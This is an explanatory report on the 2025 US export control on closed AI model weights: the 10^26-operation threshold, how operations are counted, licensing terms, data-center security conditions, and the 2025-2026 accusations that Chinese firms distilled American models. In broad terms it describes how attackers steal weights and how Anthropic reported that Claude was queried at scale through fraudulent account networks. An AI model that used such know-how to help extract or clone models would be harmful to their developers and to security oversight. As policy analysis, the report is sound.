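# Why the United States put closed AI model weights under export control in January 2025, and why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations

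## What did the United States decide to control in January 2025?

In January 2025 the United States extended its export controls to the weights of some artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the change in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the "diffusion rule" for short. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The rule covered models that had taken 10^26 or more arithmetic operations to train and whose developers had not published the weights.

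BIS had limited exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, at first to China and from October 2023 to a longer list of countries. Model weights faced export restrictions for the first time in January 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### Weights, training and operations

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters and returns text, an image or an analysis. The model's architecture is the design and arrangement of those operations. Developers first choose the architecture and write it into code, but the program returns gibberish until its weights, the numbers that determine how heavily each intermediate result counts, have useful values.

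Training sets the values of a model's weights. The developer feeds the model a large quantity of data, and an algorithm scores its output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. A language model, for instance, is given a passage of text with the next word hidden and predicts that word. The algorithm then compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights. After an enormous number of these rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned. Architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, and BIS judged that copying them may be much easier than training a new set of weights. Developers therefore treat the weights as their most valuable property.

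The weights are files, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Most people who use an advanced model never have access to its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another over a network. The weights stay on a server run by the developer or its cloud provider, and only the questions and answers are sent back and forth. The developer can refuse a request or close an account.

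A *closed-weight* model is one whose weights the developer has not published, and an *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 to itself, for example, while Meta put those of its Llama 3.1 models online in 2024. A company that sells access to a closed model around the world may still want copies in data centers near its customers, and BIS accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A control on exporting closed weights would therefore have affected companies in the ordinary course of business, as well as thieves.

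The threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The figure 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take nearly 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips working together would take about 116 days. This is consistent with BIS's description of advanced training runs, which occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months or more.

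The rule also uses total processing performance (TPP), which is easy to confuse with training operations. TPP rates how fast a chip can compute, whereas training operations count the total computation used to train a model. BIS added up the TPP of many chips to limit the size of clusters, but even a small cluster can reach 10^26 operations if it runs long enough. BIS used training operations as a proxy for what a model can do, reasoning that models of a given design tend to perform better the more computation goes into training them.

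### How an American export control works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The central part of the regulations is the Commerce Control List, a catalog of items in which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most advanced AI chips, for example, fall under ECCN 3A090. BIS created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. The 4 stands for the list's computer category, and the E stands for technology, as distinct from equipment or software.

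Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an item that is "subject to the EAR" does not necessarily need an export license. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item's control list entry, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

A license is permission from BIS for particular exports, which the exporter must apply for. BIS reviews applications with other departments, including State, Defense and Energy, and the regulations often set a presumption for the review. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a license unless the review finds a problem, while under a presumption of denial, the applicant can expect a refusal unless they overcome the presumption. A license exception lets exporters who meet its written conditions go ahead without applying. Much of the diffusion rule's practical effect came from its exceptions, because BIS first required a license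 for the whole world and then exempted large parts of the trade.

Sending a file abroad counts as an export under U.S. regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), which was in force when the diffusion rule came out, defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. A developer who copies model weights from a server in Virginia to one in Singapore has exported them, just as a dealer who ships chips there has. The diffusion rule also applied to reexports, which go from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a single foreign country.

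Even within the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, called a "deemed export". Applied strictly to weights, this would have restricted AI companies with foreign staff, but BIS waived it for people working for companies headquartered in the United States or in one of the allied destinations the rule listed.

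American jurisdiction also covers some goods made entirely abroad. Under foreign direct product rules, BIS can control a foreign-made item because it was made with American technology or with equipment that is itself under American control. The diffusion rule added such a rule for model weights, so a model trained in another country on chips under BIS's jurisdiction could fall under the same control as one trained in California.

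### The rule in three parts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes the rule as a three-pronged strategy. The prongs were chips, weights and security conditions, and all three depended on dividing the world into three groups of destinations.

The easiest terms went to the United States and 18 listed allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose these allies because their governments had taken measures to stop sensitive technology from leaking, and because it expected their companies to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list. According to Morrison Foerster,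 EU officials objected before the rule came out because they feared it would limit access to chips. The strictest terms went to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to Macau, which BIS treated the same way. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Brazil, fell in between.

On chips, BIS extended its license requirement to the entire world and then softened it by group. Buyers in the listed allies could generally go on importing the most advanced chips without a license once they had certified that they would not pass them on to the wrong hands. For the arms-embargoed destinations the existing presumption of denial stayed in place. For the countries in between, BIS rationed computing power:

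- A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a license exception. The White House put that at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster reported.
- Larger orders needed a license and counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 chips at the same rate. Up to that level BIS would presume approval, and beyond it would deny.
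- Data center operators that passed a security review could obtain a separate and much larger allowance.

BIS also required a license to export the weights of models above the threshold to any country. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States or the listed allies, which could send the weights to any destination outside the arms-embargoed group if the receiving facilities met set security standards. For recipients based outside the United States and those allies, BIS would presume denial. It set quotas for chips but not for weights. A quota on weights would have achieved little because, unlike chips, which are useful in proportion to their number, weights can be copied as many times as a recipient likes.

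The security conditions applied to the places where chips and weights would be kept. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists requirements that include checks on ownership, personnel and supply chains, as well as FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. BIS reasoned that advanced models and large clusters would end up abroad anyway, and that it could at least make them harder to steal.

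The BIS rule placed no new restriction on access to models through apps and APIs, so a customer in a country whose companies could not obtain a controlled model's weights could still query that model.

### Dates and legal status

BIS issued the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and it took legal effect that day. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 15 January. It was an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a regulation into force before collecting comments; the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to circulate a draft. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, which was also the last day for comments. They had until January 2026 to meet three of the security requirements, the same three that BIS attached to the export of weights. Companies could use the license exceptions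 from the day the rule was published.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). No exporter therefore ever had to comply with the control on model weights. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license for the Mythos and Fable models of Anthropic, an American AI developer, but it did so through a letter to the company, not under this rule (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

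### The puzzle

In January 2025, BIS decided to control the export of closed model weights, although it already controlled the chips that a foreign developer would need to train a rival model and was widening those controls in the same document. It exempted open-weight models, which a hostile government or a terrorist group could obtain most easily because anyone can download them. It identified dangerous models by the number of operations used to train them, which does not measure skill in biology or hacking, and set the threshold at 10^26, a round number that it associated with "the next generation of models". Any explanation of the rule has to cover why BIS wanted to control weights at all, why it controlled only closed ones, and why it set the threshold at 10^26.

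## Which models fell under the control, and what did exporters have to do?

The heading of ECCN 4E091 covers the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations." The rest of the entry defines those two terms and lists the models that the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded. The licensing rules are in other parts of the EAR.

The Federal Register notice contains a preamble, in which BIS explains what it is doing and why, and regulatory text that amends the EAR. The two do not always agree. Where they conflict, the regulatory text binds exporters, and the preamble is at most evidence of what the agency meant. Law firms that summarized the rule sometimes followed the preamble and sometimes the text, so their clients received different accounts of the same control. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the rule remained legally in effect even after BIS announced that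 it would not enforce it.

### Parameters and operations

BIS defined parameters as any values that a model learns during training, such as weights and biases. A bias is a number that the model adds to an intermediate result. BIS described its target as "dual-use" models, but 4E091 contains no test of what a model is for, so a chatbot and a model of protein structures would have faced the same threshold of operations.

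BIS counted the arithmetic operations used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and in any later training. Later training includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25 was therefore over the threshold. BIS did not count the work of collecting and curating data.

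BIS showed how to count operations using a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs, with one weight for each pair, so that it has N = I × O weights. Passing one piece of data forward through the layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes twice as many, or 4N. Each piece of data therefore requires 6N operations, and training on D pieces requires 6ND.

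The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much text a model can train on before it reaches 10^26 operations. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If it has a trillion weights and uses all of them on every token, training takes 6 × 10^12 operations per token, and the model reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The count depends on the arithmetic that training requires, whatever hardware the developer uses.

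BIS also set a rule for models trained on data written by other models. A developer can spend a great deal of computation on a large model, have it write training text, and then train a much smaller model on that text with relatively little. Counting only the small model's own training would miss most of the computation behind it. So if more than ten percent of a model's training operations ran on unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data toward the model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations spent training it as well.

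Suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, 30 percent of them on private text generated by a closed model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Neither training run reaches the 10^26 threshold alone, but the small model's official count includes the closed model's training operations, which bring it to at least 1.1 × 10^26. The company would need a license to export the small model but not the larger one.

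BIS added conditions to prevent evasion and overcounting. It treated checkpoints (copies saved during training) and fine-tuned versions as the same data-generating model, so a developer could not stay under ten percent by splitting data generation among near-copies. If several unpublished models had generated the data, the developer added the training operations of only the one trained with the most. Each operation counted only once, even if an early model had contributed to a later one in several ways.

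### Published models and the closed models behind them

BIS did not control the weights of any published model, however large. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, traced this to the general principle that published technology is not subject to the EAR. BIS also defended the choice by citing the economic and research value of open weights. However, the legal definition of "published" does not cover everything that the industry calls open. Another law firm, WilmerHale, advised in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* that an open-weight model's status would depend on its license terms.

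Some closed models escaped as well. In the preamble BIS described these as closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", which sounds like a comparison between two models or two training runs. Note 2 of the entry sets a more complicated test:

1. Find the most advanced published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do.
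2. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exclude any model that took fewer operations than that.

The result can differ a good deal from the number of operations actually used to train the published model. If a developer published a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations, but trained it so wastefully that others could match it with 2 × 10^26, the exclusion would stop at 2 × 10^26. The limit can also be higher than the actual number. A developer with secret, very efficient methods might publish a strong model that took only 6 × 10^25 operations. If others would need 2 × 10^26 to match it by published methods, every closed model below 2 × 10^26 would leave the control, even though no published model had reached 10^26.

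To give exporters certainty, BIS added that the figure should not fall as algorithms improve. Otherwise, a closed model that was exempt one year could have come back under control the next just because someone had published a better way to train. The exclusion could still rise, which would raise the effective threshold.

Exporters would have had trouble applying this test alone, because BIS named no benchmarks and gave no method for combining them. The entry refers to an "aggregate" of benchmarks, while the section on classification requests refers to an "average", and the two could produce different rankings. Exporters could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that evaluated advanced models. BIS did not promise that such opinions would exist. If that failed, exporters could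 submit a classification request asking BIS to decide. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested this to any client who found the comparison difficult.

It is unclear how many models this left under control in January 2025. WilmerHale reported that BIS believed no existing model met the criteria. But BIS said in the preamble only that it knew of no *open-weight* model above 10^26 operations, and such models were exempt.

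### How much training a derived model could have

Many companies train someone else's open weights further on their own data and keep the result private. BIS excluded these derived models from the control as long as the additional training stayed within a limit, but published accounts give three different figures for that limit.

| Where the margin appears | Fixed amount of extra training | Percentage |
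|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091, Note 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 operations | 25 percent |
| ArentFox Schiff | 2.5 × 10^25 operations | 25 percent |
| Preamble to the rule | 2 × 10^25 operations | 25 percent |
| WilmerHale | 10^25 operations | 10 percent |

The text of 4E091 confirms ArentFox Schiff's reading, since its only ten percent figure is in the test for machine-written data. The preamble's 2 × 10^25 is probably an error, because the 25 percent figure beside it, applied to 10^26, gives 2.5 × 10^25.

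The developer could use whichever limit was higher. The percentage applied to the figure from Note 2, the number of operations needed to match the best published model. As long as that figure stayed below 10^26, the fixed amount was larger. Above 10^26, the percentage gave the larger limit, which grew as the figure rose. If matching the best published model took 5 × 10^26 operations, a company could add 1.25 × 10^26 of its own to a published model, more than the threshold itself, and still keep the result outside the control.

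A derived model that exceeded the margin was not automatically controlled either, because it still had to meet the heading of the entry, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a company added 3 × 10^25 operations to a published model that had taken 4 × 10^25, it exceeded the margin, but the total was only 7 × 10^25, so 4E091 did not apply.

### Licenses and the two presumptions

The Commerce Department formally based the worldwide license requirement on "regional stability", one of the EAR's standing reasons for controlling an item. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) notes an additional anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

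Lawyers disagreed about how BIS would treat the applications because BIS contradicted itself within two pages of the preamble. It first wrote that it would presume denial for "every license application" involving these weights, because a single theft could do permanent harm, and then that it would presume approval for the listed allies. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reported a presumption of denial for every application, while ArentFox Schiff and the client alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* reported a presumption of approval for the listed allies.

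The regulation supports neither reading in full. Section 742.6(b)(14), which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, sets a presumption of denial for end users with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside the listed allies. It contains no presumption for anyone else. BIS wrote an explicit presumption of approval for the listed allies into the same part of the EAR, but only for chips. Companies from the listed allies therefore did not face the presumption of denial that Trade Compliance Resource Hub described. BIS had stated that it intended to approve their applications, but the regulation did not promise approval.

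The presumption in the regulation also depends on where a company has its headquarters, while the one in the preamble depends on where the weights are going. For weights going to a Brazilian company's London office, BIS would have presumed approval under the preamble and denial under the regulation. The regulation makes more sense here, because the London office could send the weights to São Paulo within minutes.

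The regulation and its preamble also describe the waiver for foreign staff differently. In the regulation, BIS limited it to "permanent regular employees" of companies from the United States or another listed ally, while in the preamble it more loosely included "persons employed" by those companies. An Indian company's research laboratory in California did not qualify, so the company would have needed a license before its Indian engineers could work with a controlled model's weights. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

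### License Exception AIA

Most transfers between companies in the listed allies would not have required a license application, because License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) covered them. It was the only exception available for 4E091. BIS specifically ruled out License Exception STA, which exporters use to send many other sensitive items to close American allies.

For weights, eligibility for AIA depended on where the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered. A French company's data center in Brazil could therefore qualify if it met the security requirements for storage, while a Brazilian company's data center in France could not.

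Read literally, section 740.27 applied the storage requirement even to recipients inside the listed allies, such as a British company's data center in London. The general authorization for those recipients covers chips and related software, and the only paragraph that authorizes exports of weights attaches the requirement without regard to location. This reading fits the preamble, where BIS warned exporters that they could not use the exception unless the recipient had taken the security measures. WilmerHale, however, described the requirement as an extra condition for recipients outside the listed allies, which would have exempted the London data center.

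Exporters of weights had less paperwork than exporters of chips. Chip buyers had to sign a certification before their first shipment, and exporters had to send it to BIS. WilmerHale told clients that AIA's certification and reporting requirements also covered weights, but section 740.27 applies those requirements only to chips and other hardware. Exporters of weights still had to keep records of their use of the exception.

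### Weights trained in other countries

The foreign direct product rule for weights applied when a model met the terms of 4E091 and a plant outside the United States had produced its weights with equipment subject to the EAR. BIS applied the manufacturing term "plant" to data centers, explaining that the chips and servers used in training would count as "major components" of a plant.

American jurisdiction could therefore extend through two stages of production. If a factory in Taiwan made a chip with American technology, the chip fell under the EAR through an older foreign direct product rule, which BIS extended to all destinations in the same document. If a developer in India then trained a model on thousands of those chips, the model's weights fell under the EAR as well, even if no American company took part in the training.

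BIS also made it difficult to remove weights from its jurisdiction. Their status did not change after fine-tuning or after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Developers could not avoid BIS jurisdiction by doing the last stage of training on uncontrolled chips.

The rule would not have covered weights from a training run that used no chips under American jurisdiction. BIS thought such runs were unlikely because reaching 10^26 operations required advanced chips, and many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. Chinese chips were the obvious alternative, but using them also carried legal risk. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on the day BIS abandoned the diffusion rule, it warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US export controls.

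The foreign direct product rule contains a drafting error. For the licensing policy on foreign-made weights, it cites the paragraph on chips, which limits exports by total processing performance and makes no sense for weights. BIS stated in the preamble that it would treat foreign and American weights the same way, and that is the only workable reading of the rule.

### What cloud providers had to ask

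A company can train a large model without owning chips by renting a cloud provider's servers and taking the weights when training ends. BIS was concerned about foreign companies doing this through American subsidiaries. The provider would hand the weights to the subsidiary inside the United States, which could then send them to its parent abroad.

BIS added red flag 28 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists the signs that should make an exporter stop and ask questions. It applied when a provider helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed allies. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to obtain one. BIS warned that if the weights were exported without a license, the provider "will have aided and abetted" the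 violation.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff thought this could become a "vast expansion" of the EAR into training services sold inside the United States. Another firm, WilmerHale, read the warning as a sign that BIS would hold providers liable under a strict liability provision, which doesn't require the government to prove that they knew of the violation or intended it. The concern is reasonable, because a provider can see how much computing power a customer rents but may know little about the training data, which could decide whether a model was controlled under the ten percent test. But a run of 10^26 operations takes so many chips that a provider would have had few customers to question.

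BIS imposed related limits on data centers outside the United States. Buyers of chips under License Exception AIA had to certify that they would not rent them to companies from outside the listed allies for training controlled models. Operators that obtained the larger chip allowances through a security review could not train a controlled model outside the listed allies without permission. They could fine-tune one there, using up to 25 percent as many operations as its original training, and they could let customers anywhere query it.

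### Four invented models

For the cases below, suppose at first that matching the best published model would take 8 × 10^25 operations.

If an American company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and does not publish the weights, 4E091 applies, because the count exceeds both 10^26 and the 8 × 10^25 needed to match the best published model. The company may copy the weights to its own data center in Singapore under License Exception AIA if the facility meets the security requirements. It needs a license to give them to a university in Brazil, and BIS will review the application with a presumption of denial. The university can still use the model through an API.

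Suppose that a year later another developer publishes a stronger model, trained with 5 × 10^26 operations by efficient, publicly known methods. The American company's model took 3 × 10^26 operations, fewer than are needed to match the published one, so it drops out of 4E091. The company no longer needs a license under that entry to send the weights to Brazil, although the EAR's separate restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply. If the published model had been trained inefficiently and others could match it with 2.5 × 10^26 operations, the company's model would have remained under control.

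Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A company downloads it, adds 2 × 10^25 operations of training on its own documents and does not publish the result. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but the additional training is within the margin of 2.5 × 10^25, so the company needs no license under 4E091. A client who relied on WilmerHale's margin of 10^25 would have applied for one. If the company had added 3 × 10^25 operations, the additional training would have exceeded the margin and the total would have been 1.2 × 10^26, so the control would have applied.

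For example, an Indian company might train a closed model in India with 2 × 10^26 operations, on chips that a Taiwanese factory made with American technology. The foreign direct product rule would make the weights subject to the EAR. The company could run the model on its own servers and sell access to it without a license. It would need a license to give the weights to another Indian company, which is a transfer within a foreign country. It would also need one to copy them to its own subsidiary in London, because the subsidiary's parent is in India. BIS would review both applications with a presumption of denial. A French company with the same model and chips could send the weights to its London subsidiary under License Exception AIA if the data center there met the security requirements.

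## Why control model weights as well as chips?

A government or company that wants an advanced AI model can train one or steal one that somebody else has trained. The chip controls that BIS began in 2022 made training harder, but they did much less against theft, because running a finished model takes far less computing than creating it. By the formula BIS gave for counting operations, a model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to produce one token of text. At that rate, the 10^26 training operations that bring a model to the threshold would be enough to produce about 50 trillion tokens. A thief with one percent as many operations could still produce 500 billion tokens, the length of several million novels.

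### The case for the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that a copied architecture and its code are unusable without the weights, and that countries of concern could not train their own weights without thousands of advanced chips. The controls on chips and weights therefore depended on each other. If the chip controls worked, theft would become the quickest way to get an advanced model, whereas a rival that could still get enough chips could train its own and would have less need to steal one. BIS did not expect the chip controls to hold perfectly, and cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

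Developers of the most advanced models usually add safeguards that stop an app or API from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily than someone with an account, and the developer cannot detect this or cut off their access.

BIS was also worried that theft could not be undone. Smuggled chips wear out, and the buyer can't copy them. A thief can copy stolen weights with ordinary computers and send them anywhere "instantaneously", as BIS put it, so a terrorist organization that obtained them once could have the model's full capabilities permanently. Export controls on most goods are still useful when some of the goods leak, because leakage is slow and expensive for the buyer, but a single leak of a model's weights may be enough to defeat the control. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights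 of its first Llama model, and within about a week copies were circulating on the open internet.

### Why BIS chose conditions over a ban

BIS held that exporting an advanced model to any country raises the risk of theft or diversion, even if the recipient has passed a security review and the country is an ally with strong export controls. Each additional copy adds a building, a network and more people with access. Taken alone, this reasoning supports keeping the weights in the United States.

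BIS gave two reasons against controlling model weights. Keeping copies of the weights near foreign customers helps American developers compete, and BIS considered American companies' lead in AI a national security interest in itself. Companies abroad may also find valuable uses for advanced models that American companies would miss. The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to tailor its controls to core technologies that could pose a serious threat, and to keep monitoring how the controls affect American leadership.

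So BIS allowed the weights to leave the country under certain conditions. It described this as a staged release, which would give governments and developers time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread around the world. This goal is more modest and realistic than keeping a model secret forever, because a control that delays a new model's spread by a year or two can succeed even if the weights eventually get out.

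### The storage conditions

BIS put the security conditions in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR, a nineteen-paragraph code for data center operators that wanted the larger chip allowances. Companies that received weights under License Exception AIA had to meet only paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

Paragraph 14 covers the building and its computers. The data center had to meet FedRAMP High and nine further controls from the same federal catalog, and an outside assessor accredited by FedRAMP had to attest to this every year. The operator had to classify the weights and any secret training techniques at the highest level of the government's scale for unclassified information. It also needed ways to detect tampering and procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. The server rooms could not have windows, and the operator needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection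 system with a 15-minute response time.

Paragraph 15 covers model weights. The operator had to store them on dedicated devices that no other organization used, and to log how people used the model. It also had to review every interface, such as an API or an administrator's remote login, through which someone could reach the weights directly or indirectly. For each one, the operator had to work out how much output the interface's legitimate purpose required, then cap the output at that rate and monitor it.

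The cap on outbound data works because weights are large. A trillion weights stored in two bytes each take up two terabytes, while a long conversation with the model takes up tens of kilobytes. If no interface can send out much more than it needs to, a thief has to copy the weights out slowly, which gives the operator more time to notice.

BIS set a stricter standard for any interface whose permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less. Such an interface could give access only through a narrow, well-defined API, such as one that answers queries, and the operator had to secure that API against extraction. For the two-terabyte model, the stricter standard applies at about 127 kilobytes a second or more, which is slower than most home internet connections. A service that answers thousands of customers at once would exceed that rate, but it would normally run through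 a narrow API already. Administrators would have found the requirement harder to meet, because their remote logins and backup links can usually move any kind of file.

Paragraph 18 required the operator to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems. Before letting someone in unescorted, the operator had to check US sanctions lists and turn away anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed destination or Macau. It could give access to a former employee of a private Chinese company, but only after looking into any continuing ties. It also had to run a program to detect insiders who might steal or leak.

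These three paragraphs had a later deadline than the rest of the rule, so for eight months companies could apparently have used License Exception AIA to send controlled weights to a facility that met none of the conditions.

### RAND's study of attackers and defenses

How much protection such measures give depends on who is trying to break in. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, an American policy research organization. They described the weights as an AI developer's "crown jewels", because an attacker who takes them gets the benefit of everything the developer has spent on data, algorithms and computing.

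They identified 38 distinct methods of attack, which fall into nine categories according to *Picking AI's Brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. One category is running unauthorized code on the developer's machines through a known flaw that the developer has not patched or a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about. Another is taking over the credentials of someone who already has access.

The RAND team then ranked attackers by resources, from opportunistic criminals seeking money to state operations with very large budgets, and estimated how feasible each method would be for each kind of attacker. They also defined five security levels, according to a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study (Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*). A developer can use a scale like this to assess which attackers its defenses would stop.

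BIS set the same conditions for every recipient, although it feared both terrorist groups and foreign governments, which differ greatly in their ability to attack. The US government does not rely on FedRAMP High to protect its own secrets, and a data center built to that standard probably would not withstand a foreign intelligence service that had made a particular model a priority. The dedicated devices and output caps in paragraph 15 go further than that standard because they are aimed at the copying of very large files. The conditions look fairly strong against criminals and careless insiders.

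The same difficulty would have grown with time. Nevo told VentureBeat that the main concern was the capabilities of future models, not current ones. As models become more useful to governments, more of the most capable attackers in RAND's range will want them, so a fixed security standard will give less protection each year.

### What the license added

A license requirement does not stop thieves directly, but even if theft was the main danger, BIS needed one to make companies protect their weights. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers, but not over computer security in general. BIS could therefore set a security standard for a data center in Brazil only by forbidding the export of weights to it and then permitting the export on conditions, which the license requirement made legally binding.

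Licensing also applied to voluntary transfers. A developer might sell a copy of its weights to a partner with poor security, or to a company that would pass them on to a hostile government, and the presumption of denial was aimed at such sales. It is unclear how many it would have prevented, since BIS assessed that developers kept the most advanced closed weights closely held. Developers had strong commercial reasons to do so without any rule.

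BIS also defended the worldwide license requirement as a way to scrutinize risky transactions. But it would have seen few transfers of weights, because most would have gone through License Exception AIA, which required no reports for weights. BIS would have learned mainly by asking where the copies were.

A larger gap is that the conditions applied only to exported copies. A developer that kept its weights only on its own servers in the United States had no storage conditions to meet under the new control. This fits BIS's reasoning, which was about the added risk from exports. But a thief will go after the least protected copy, wherever it is. If an American developer guarded its weights less well at home than BIS required abroad, strict conditions on a data center in Singapore would have done little to keep the model safe. BIS was therefore relying on developers to protect the original copies.

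### API access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not restrict apps and APIs because it wanted people around the world to benefit from advanced models, and it thought it could allow this while controlling where the weights were stored. In Supplement No. 10, BIS told data center operators that they could provide API access, and that this would be prohibited only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing resources in the United States. Without that condition, a customer refused by a data center in Malaysia could have sent the same question to one in Virginia.

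Competitors can copy some of what a model has learned from its answers, even when the weights never leave the developer's servers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, by sending a large number of prompts and training its own model to give similar responses. The competitor never receives the weights, so ECCN 4E091 does not cover what it obtains.

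### The distillation disputes of 2025 and 2026

American developers soon accused Chinese competitors of doing this. In 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap R1 model had just surprised the industry, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) recounts. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, writing that DeepSeek and others were trying to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026).

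The most detailed account from a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
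| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It reported that the companies got around this through resellers who ran large networks of accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which yields training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

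The output caps in BIS's storage conditions would not have prevented this. If an average exchange produced four kilobytes of text, 16 million exchanges would total 64 gigabytes, about three percent of the size of the two-terabyte model. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, the companies could have collected all the text without approaching a limit designed to stop someone from copying the weights.

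Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's evidence, which consists of network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. None of the three companies had replied publicly by the time TechInformed covered the story.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made broader accusations. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and asserted that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies inferred from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and not a supplement to it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026)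 pointed out that neither the agencies' account nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

Some of the agencies' details don't fit together either. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. This is a reason to treat the list with caution, though it doesn't disprove the accusation.

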